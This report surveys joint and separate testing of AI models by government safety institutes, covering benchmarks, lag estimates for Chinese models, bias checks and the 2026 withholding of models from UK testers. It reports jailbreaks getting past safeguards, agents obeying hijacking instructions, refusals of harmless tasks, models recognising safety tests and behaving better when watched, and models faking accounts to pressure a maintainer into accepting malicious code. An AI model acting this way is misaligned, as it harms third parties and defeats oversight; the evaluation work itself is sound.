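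In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average (33% to 57%, depending on the language) and the smaller one about 23% (14% to 35%). These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

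Canada's analysts found the same problem in Farsi. Both models resisted some hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed more often to use the translated tools. The analysts concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi rather than more careful, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Two models served as judges this time, and they did worse than the single judge had done with chat responses. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. When they disagreed, the models were usually more lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

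One joint report gives two figures for the larger model's English pass rate, 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's, perhaps because the two teams treated ungradable tasks differently.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. All three started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word.

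Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time. They tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, doubled the token limit, reworded the prompt and removed one of the agent's tools. Analysts also estimated how success would change with fewer tokens or fewer attempts.

The choice of benchmark affected success rates far more than any setting did. In one set of baseline runs, model E solved about 68% of Intercode attempts and 11% of Cybench attempts, and model F solved 57% and 8%. An institute that wanted a domestic model to look harmless could report only its results on the harder benchmark.

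Rewording the prompt had no significant effect. Neither did removing a tool, because the agents usually found a workaround. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes, but in AISI's later tests, stronger models kept improving up to 50 million tokens. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might behave differently.

Higher temperatures lowered model E's success rate but left model F's unchanged. So if institute A happened to choose a temperature that suited its home model, the two-country check described above would show a bias where there was none.

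The analysts fitted a statistical model to all these runs to separate the effects of benchmark, task, AI model, tokens, tools, prompt and temperature, but they did not include a term for which institute ran the test. Because each institute varied different settings, adding one would have done little to isolate the institute's effect in most of the data. But all three ran the same baseline, and publishing those scores side by side would have been an easy way to show whether institutes with identical instructions get identical results.

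Agreement between the three institutes would not have proved their results right, because they used the same materials. The US centre took no part in the exercise, but it had written the version of Cybench that all three used. One Intercode task gave the wrong filename, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. Faults like these produce correlated errors, which adding more institutes would not average out.

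### Settling differences before publication

Whether institutes should reconcile their results before publishing depends on why the results differ. Singapore's first GSM8K score was wrong because the set-up marked the model as failing problems it could solve. Singapore might never have found the error alone, since 89.9% looks plausible without another tester's 96% to compare it with.

None of the SQuAD 2.0 scores was wrong in that sense. Together they showed that the model's performance depended heavily on its instructions, which an agreed average of 77.8 would have hidden. The teams sensibly published all three scores with the prompts used to get them.

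Reconciling results is riskier when most of the institutes share a fault and the outlier is right, because people look for mistakes in the odd result and tend not to check the matching ones. In the pilot, the teams found specific causes for Singapore's low score, so the correction was probably sound. But an institute with an awkward finding about an ally's model could come under pressure to adjust its method until the finding went away. None of the published reports suggests that this happened, but a report containing only the agreed figures would not show it.

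Agreeing on prompts beforehand, as the members did for the multilingual exercise, avoids such pressure. But it also prevents any gap from appearing, so a poor choice that everyone shares may go unnoticed.

Joint drafting can let errors through as well. Participants from nine members contributed to the report on the agent exercise, but it is inconsistent about which model's performance dropped at high temperatures. The detailed results repeatedly identify model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest setting and the highest. The list of key findings names model F instead, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake.

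As a partial remedy, the pilot teams discussed registering the method in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. Institutes could also submit their raw scores before seeing anyone else's, much as national measurement laboratories do when they compare measurements. They could then publish those scores next to the corrected ones, with a reason for each change, so that readers could still see where the institutes had first disagreed.

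### Who ran the models

A long list of participants does not guarantee that many of them could have caught a biased result. The role coding by Adan and colleagues runs to 29 records, because the United States missed the last exercise. In outline, they found these roles in the published reports:

| Member | Pilot (2024) | Multilingual exercise (2025) | Agent exercise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
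| UK | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| US | Led, ran models | Advised on analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Not named | Led, ran models | Translated and graded |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not named | Supplied a hacking benchmark, graded | Wrote tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Translated and graded | Ran models |
| EU | Not named | Advised on analysis | Ran models |
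| Canada | Not named | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
| Kenya | Not named | Graded | Wrote tasks, translated and graded |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Canada is a rich country, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Canada did the translation and grading for Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for both, and helped study the cybersecurity transcripts.

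Adan and colleagues caution that the records are limited evidence. A report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and the pilot's write-up names only its three leaders. An institute may also have chosen to specialise in languages.

Their main argument is that a country can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. Kenya had a larger role in the agent exercise than in the earlier multilingual one, and wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks, wrote the grading guide and led the analysis. The automated judges were especially unreliable in Kiswahili, and nothing in the public record shows that Kenya's staff had the right to rerun a test if they doubted the result.

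As a remedy, Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and computing power, on written terms that last several years. Each would also lead at least one strand, including its metrics and scoring. Participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the datasets and tools they helped build.

Running the models is probably the most valuable part of joint testing for a relying state. The pilot, the multilingual exercise and the cybersecurity strand used open-weight models, so no developer could block the tests by refusing access. Singapore also put the multilingual datasets and metrics on Moonshot for anyone to use.

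Leading a strand would give a country more say over what counts as harm. It could also weaken the check on bias if each institute leads a strand that nobody else runs, because institutes can check each other only when they run the same test on the same model. The exercises already divided the work to save effort. In the multilingual exercise, Japan reran the Japanese tests and Australia reran the Mandarin ones, but only Singapore ran the tests in the other eight languages.

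The members' claims about the exercises mostly concern method. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the focus as "improving testing methods, not ranking models". The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) praises members for pooling technical and language skills and calls the result a critical investment in trustworthy AI. AISI has since argued that people will trust and adopt AI only if they share an understanding of why it behaves as it does.

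The corrected maths score and the native-speaker grading are good evidence that the joint exercises improved testing methods. But none of the exercises tested whether an institute favours its home firms. They also did little about withholding, because a government cannot easily keep an open-weight model from foreign testers. By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise.

### The US and UK tests of unreleased models

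The US centre and the UK institute had already run a more ambitious exercise in late 2024, when they tested two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before release. The US centre had signed agreements with both companies, and NIST announced at the time that it planned to give them feedback, working closely with its British partners.

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests in the exercises they called joint. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they tested the model independently but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. In both cases, they shared findings with the developer before release.

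On hacking skills, the two institutes reached different pictures of the same models. Each compared the new model with the best of several earlier ones:

| New model | US centre, 40 public challenges | UK institute, 47 public and private challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5%, against 35% for the best earlier model | 36%, against 29%, at "apprentice" level |
| o1 | 45%, against 35% | 46%, against 46%, at "apprentice" level; 79%, against 90%, at "technical non-expert" level |

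A ministry that read only the American results would have concluded that o1 was a clear advance on earlier models and that Claude was not. The British results suggested the reverse. Some of these gaps are tiny, and the US centre's 2.5-point gap for Claude amounts to one challenge out of 40. The different sets of challenges are a more likely reason for the disagreement than a consistent US bias towards domestic firms. Both models were American, so such a bias would not explain why the US centre's results were less alarming than the British ones for Claude but more alarming for o1.

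The results agreed better on safeguards, which the institutes tested only on Claude. Both institutes found that known jailbreaks could routinely get past the safeguards in the version they tested. A state relying on these results can put more weight on that finding, because the UK team used some private jailbreaks and the US team used public ones.

The o1 report also shows how two evaluators can share a weakness. Both institutes tested an early version of o1 that struggled to use tools, and both adapted their software to work around this. They cautioned that a version better at using tools might score higher, and that their error bars did not cover the effect of a different agent design.

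The US and UK institutes published a good deal about their methods. The o1 report gives the number of attempts, the limit of 100 messages per attempt on the American hacking tests, and how the institutes calculated uncertainty. The technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also includes the prompt for an automated grader.

The UK institute did not publish its findings on Claude's biological capabilities, and the o1 report has a biology chapter from the US institute but none from the UK institute. For Claude, the institutes stated the omission, so readers knew that a second set of findings was missing. This still falls short of the selective disclosure that the Canadian institute favours, because the UK institute withheld all its biology findings rather than only the dangerous details. A ministry in a third country therefore had only one institute's results on biological risk,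 where it might most have wanted a second.

Cooperation continued in 2025, with more emphasis on finding and fixing security flaws. NIST described work that the US centre had completed with the UK institute on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* present the arrangement as voluntary and continuing. CyberScoop reported that the UK institute had also spent several months helping OpenAI test safeguards against biological misuse. Other governments learned about much of this work from the tested companies' own blog posts, which described the resulting improvements.

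By May 2026, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The UK institute was publishing evaluations under its own name, including an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

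## When different institutes evaluate the same model separately

When two institutes test a model separately, nobody reconciles their results before publication. If the results agree, a state that relies on them learns more than it would from a single figure the institutes had agreed on, and if they disagree, it can look for the reason. The best-documented cases are open-weight models from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models).

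### British and American estimates

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the UK institute and the US centre both published results for it in July. Each expressed the model's ability as a lag, meaning the number of months between its release and that of an earlier American model with similar scores.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. The testers gave each model 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest require at least ten years of security experience. Each model also made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, at a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network.

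The US centre's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses different hacking tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University. The centre also tested software engineering, science and mathematics. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, also included abstract reasoning.

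| Model | Tester | Tests | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | US centre | Hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK institute | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK institute | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US centre | All subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
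| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK institute | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK institute | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | At least 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US centre | All subjects | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |

The institutes' agreement on GLM-5.2 is impressive because they used different hacking tests and still matched it to the same model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Their estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag look further apart, at 5 and 8 months, but the American figure covers five subjects and the British one only hacking.

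AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model at hacking in its day. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also says it did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them a little.

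One pair of scores gives a rough idea of how much results can differ without any national motive. On 23 July, the two institutes published a joint test of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, whereas the US centre's own assessment two weeks earlier gave 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. The benchmark and the model were the same, and the US centre took part both times. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference. A ministry should therefore not suspect either of two institutes of bias just because their scores differ by two or three points.

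The joint test also meant that, at least at first, readers had one set of results when they might have had two to compare. AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other two models once Moonshot published its parameters, but the two institutes tested it together before then.

### How a score becomes a number of months

The US centre combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

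p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Analysts estimate the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scale the scores so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. The centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

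Converting a difference in ability into months requires another judgment. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 151.6, just above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi's lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. The data cannot settle which is fairer, because the margin of error on Kimi's score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both of the other scores. Two honest institutes could therefore report lags three months apart even if they agreed on every test result.

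Epoch's averages also depend on which models it compares. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, while the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. The British and American estimates all fall within the 4-to-14-month range, so Epoch's figures don't suggest that either institute is badly wrong. But they are too imprecise to reveal a bias of a month or two.

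Observers also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read the US centre's May chart as showing a widening American lead, and contrasted it with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis in which the gap stays roughly constant. AISI, looking only at hacking and open-weight models, found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

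The first two trends may be compatible. Suppose the leading American models gain 20 points of ability a month and Chinese models follow eight months behind, so the gap is 160 points. If both then speed up to 40 points a month, the lag is still eight months but the gap grows to 320 points. The centre wrote only that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months. Two months later, it put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall, which suggests it was not determined to show China falling behind.

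The gap between US and Chinese models can look almost closed when it is expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage gap doesn't contradict a lag of several months. In the US centre's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that most good models now answer correctly, but 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

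### The American evaluations of DeepSeek

The US centre's first evaluation of DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025, caused the main dispute about bias. Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the centre has to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. This evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

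NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies GPT-5 mini as the American model that did similar work at 35% lower cost.

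Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford called it a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes uncensored open models and so has a different interest at stake, but several of the essay's charges are specific enough to check.

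Hartford's complaint that the centre left out other open models is only partly right. The centre left out Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, but it included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The scores for gpt-oss help Hartford's case more than its absence would have. In a table from the centre's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that December, GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of them and lost only on the two hacking tests. The best US model did therefore beat DeepSeek, but Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" was not true of the models that a hospital could run on its own servers. A ministry that wants to keep patient records in the building would care most about the comparison with gpt-oss.

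The essay also objects that the centre looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. This is a fair criticism of the choice of test. Although the centre put the same questions to American models, a test that counts only Communist Party talking points cannot detect an American slant.

Hartford's loudest complaint is that the evaluation found no backdoors or spying in the model files, and NIST's announcement doesn't report any. This dispute is about the word "adversary" and what readers would infer from it, so further testing of DeepSeek couldn't resolve it. The same is true of the centre's remark that Kimi K2 Thinking was "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. On two hacking benchmarks, "modest" fits the Cybench score, which stayed at 40.0%, better than the CVE-Bench score, which rose from 36.7% to 50.5%.

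### Choosing tests, comparisons and settings

The charge that the centre's choice of tests favours American models came up again in May 2026. The centre wrote that V4 Pro looked about as good as models two months old in DeepSeek's own results, but was eight months behind in the centre's tests. In support of its figure, the centre said it had chosen the benchmarks before seeing results, and that two of them were not public, so the models could not have learned the answers. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation.

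These are good precautions, but an institute can still choose tests in advance that suit its home models. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in mathematics or science, and lost most heavily on abstract puzzles, hacking and translating software between programming languages. Giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag.

The private tests, which outsiders cannot rerun, don't explain the whole gap. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, the centre's private software test, and by 14 on the public CTF-Archive, though the centre estimated DeepSeek's CTF-Archive score from only part of the benchmark. There was also a long lag on the UK institute's simulated network. These models do seem weak at long practical tasks.

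The centre's account of DeepSeek's claims was less careful. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical paper says that V4 trails the best models by about 3 to 6 months. The centre did not mention this estimate and instead inferred a figure of two months from the company's scores. The actual disagreement was between eight months and 3 to 6, a smaller gap than between eight and two.

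The choice of comparison model matters even more for cost. The centre excluded American models that cost much more per token than V4 Pro, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, its nearest equal in hacking, and found that a solved task cost $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus, about 45 times as much. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a buyer who read only the American page would think the price difference was small.

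Safeguard settings pose a subtler problem. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, the US centre tested the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. It tested their safety with those safeguards on, as the public uses them. GLM-5.2 had no system-level safeguards in either test, as would be the case on a user's own server. Each choice makes sense, and the centre disclosed both, but together they show the American models at their most capable in one chapter and their safest in another, and the public can't use a version that is both.

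Other details make a crude bias against Chinese models less likely. The centre ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also published a result in the model's favour, reporting that no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it.

An evaluation by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, was harsher in one respect. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US centre found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused to build an attack step by step as an agent. The results probably differ because the evaluators set different kinds of task, and the two agree on agent tasks.

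### Estimating tilt by subtraction

Arguments about individual choices could go on forever, so it would be useful to have a number for the total tilt. The earlier check with models from two countries can provide one if each institute scores its own country's model and the other's:

| | A's home model | B's home model |
|---|---|---|
| Institute A's score | 80 | 70 |
| Institute B's score | 76 | 72 |
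| A's score minus B's | 4 | −2 |

Institute A scores the model from its own country 4 points higher than Institute B does, and the model from B's country 2 points lower. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives 4 − (−2) = 6 points, which is the two institutes' combined tilt toward their own countries' models.

To see why this works, suppose each score is the model's true ability T, plus the effect m of that institute's method, plus a tilt t if the model is from home. Then:

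gap on A's model = (T_A + m_A + t_A) − (T_A + m_B) = m_A − m_B + t_A

gap on B's model = (T_B + m_A) − (T_B + m_B + t_B) = m_A − m_B − t_B

first gap − second gap = t_A + t_B

The true abilities and the methods both cancel out. If A allowed more tokens and this raised both of its scores by 10 points, to 90 and 80, the answer would still be 6.

The subtraction gives only the sum of the tilts. A might account for all 6 points, or B might, or each might favour its own model by 3. A could even favour its model by 10 while B marks its own down by 4 to look fair. A neutral third institute could separate the two tilts, though it is hard to find one that both sides accept as neutral. If it scored A's home model 78 and B's 72, A's model would lead by 6 points, compared with 10 in A's tests and 4 in B's. A's tilt would then be 4 points and B's would be 2.

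A method that helps one model more than the other can distort the result. For example, if a Chinese institute used Z.ai's mathematics prompt and an American one didn't, and the prompt helped only GLM, the subtraction would show a tilt of several points even if both institutes were fair.

Random error is a problem too. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are unrelated, the tilt has a standard error of √(4 × 2²) = 4 points. The 95% range around a tilt of 6 points then runs from about −2 to 14, which includes zero. Averaging 16 such pairs of models would cut the standard error to 1 point and narrow the range to about 4 to 8, again if the errors are unrelated.

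A real estimate would need dozens of models from both countries. Both institutes would have to test the same versions on the same tasks with the same scoring rules, record their settings and publish results for each task. The tasks should also be hard enough to leave room for scores to differ, unlike the school mathematics benchmark on which GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%.

The American, British and independent evaluations of these Chinese models include no comparable pair. The British and American results come closest, but none of the models they compare is British. Both institutes rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, so the US centre does not seem to favour American models more than the UK institute does. However, if both favour them equally, subtracting one institute's result from the other's would give zero and the shared bias would not show.

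The US centre's natural counterpart would be a Chinese evaluator. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, both publish safety evaluations. The subtraction would require one of them to score the same American and Chinese models as the centre, on the same tasks.

### What agreement is worth

The British and American results on GLM-5.2 agree even though most of the tests were different, which is decent evidence that both are right. But the American centre ran its agents on the UK institute's Inspect software, so the same error could still affect both results.

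The models can also cause a shared error. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning included a remark that one scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, every institute that tests it may report good behaviour.

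A ministry can check a suspicious score fairly easily if the model is open-weight. The US centre downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. A university hired by the ministry could do the same and test the model in the ministry's own language. The developer could not then give the university a better-behaved version than the one the hospitals would use. But when British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were released, the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their hacking tests.

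The ministry can repeat much less of the testing on closed models. Even in the comparisons with GLM-5.2, outsiders can rerun only the tests of GLM-5.2 itself, because the American developers gave the US centre special versions of their models with safeguards switched off. If the centre had scored those models too generously, a ministry could not find out by testing the public versions. It would need another institute with the same privileged access, which a government can easily interrupt, as the White House showed in September 2026.

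## Models withheld from British testers in 2026

The UK institute's early access to American models depends on the developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take new legislation. During 2026 the US government also began to influence who got access to new models, and that autumn the institute lost early access to at least one of the most capable models.

### From an export order to requests

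In June 2026 the US government placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the models' hacking abilities had raised fears in Washington and on Wall Street. The temporary restrictions effectively banned foreign users from both models, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

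The same month, two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

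In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the US government was now deciding who could use new frontier models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each ran an early-access programme for chosen partners, and that the government now had to approve both partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary. An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

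Both accounts could be accurate. A company that has just seen a competitor withdraw its best models under an export order will probably treat a request almost as an instruction, even if no law requires it to agree.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It built the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, loosened the safeguards, and offered it only to approved partners. Eight days later, several outlets repeated a Financial Times report that the UK AI Security Institute had not received the model before release. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

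Nobody denied that the institute lacked access to the model. Anthropic's announcement had said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The UK's Cabinet Office replied only that the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access.

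It is less clear who decided to withhold the model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, writes that Anthropic "declined to submit" it, which makes it sound like the company's choice. Ruberry also reports fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government suggests that officials had at least some say.

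Anthropic may also have had its own reason for withholding models. In July the UK institute discovered that models in its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the tests. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real harm. Anthropic had also paused testing after cyber incidents. Kobie's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reported its return to testing under new security rules on the day Mythos 5.1 came out.

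A developer in that position might well hesitate to send a stronger model with looser safeguards to a test site that had recently leaked. This is a guess, though, and the American explanation that emerged later that month was unrelated to the incident.

### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

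Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and the White House answered neither of them. The stated reasons for the request therefore come from one unnamed official, who said it was made "because they're American companies" and because the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models.

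The security argument has some force because a model that is good at finding flaws might find them in American government networks, and each extra copy adds to the risk of theft or mishandling. That would justify a delay while officials fixed the flaws. But it doesn't explain why an ally's testers had to wait instead of working alongside the Americans, as they had done with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. The other reason is a claim to go first, which would apply even to a harmless model.

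The official said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the UK institute tested in the week of its release in early September. OpenAI rated that model's hacking ability as "critical", so danger alone can't explain why Britain got GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1. The request set an order of testing and did not forbid British tests, so US agencies may have already finished with GPT-6 Astra. The policy may also have been newer or less strict than the official suggested.

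### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times carried the Reuters version of the story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had received no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the report the next day and said that Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access.

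Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but was more cautious about how long this would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes the minister as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the Politico story and the reversal, which is how long the request was public. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by 11 October, and neither Stan nor Reuters reports that the institute then received it. A hold of that length could cover a large part of the time in which a model is the newest of its kind. Mythos 5, for example, was already out in June, and Anthropic replaced it on 1 September.

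### Which models reached the institute

Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is firmly known to have missed. On 22 September, two days before the Politico story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as the models the request concerned and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had declined to submit that month. Kelly relies on the Politico report, and neither company had answered Kelly's questions.

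| Model | Developer | Release (2026) | What the UK institute had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | By June | In its tests by July |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Tested it in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly no early access, unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly no early access, unconfirmed |
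| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | Tested it with safeguards off, start date not given |

The institute kept publishing during the gap. On 29 September, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported results from tests in which the model invented identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, much as Mythos 5 had tried to do to a real one in July. A reader of the institute's output that week would have seen new results on a leading American model, with nothing in them to show that another model was missing.

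The best evidence that British testers have kept their access since then is a 1 December report, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers put the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs.

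All the models ran with their hacking safeguards disabled. The public cannot get such versions, so OpenAI must have cooperated. The report's abstract doesn't give the dates of the tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra was already public when the results appeared, so the institute may have had access to the model weeks before its release or only afterwards.

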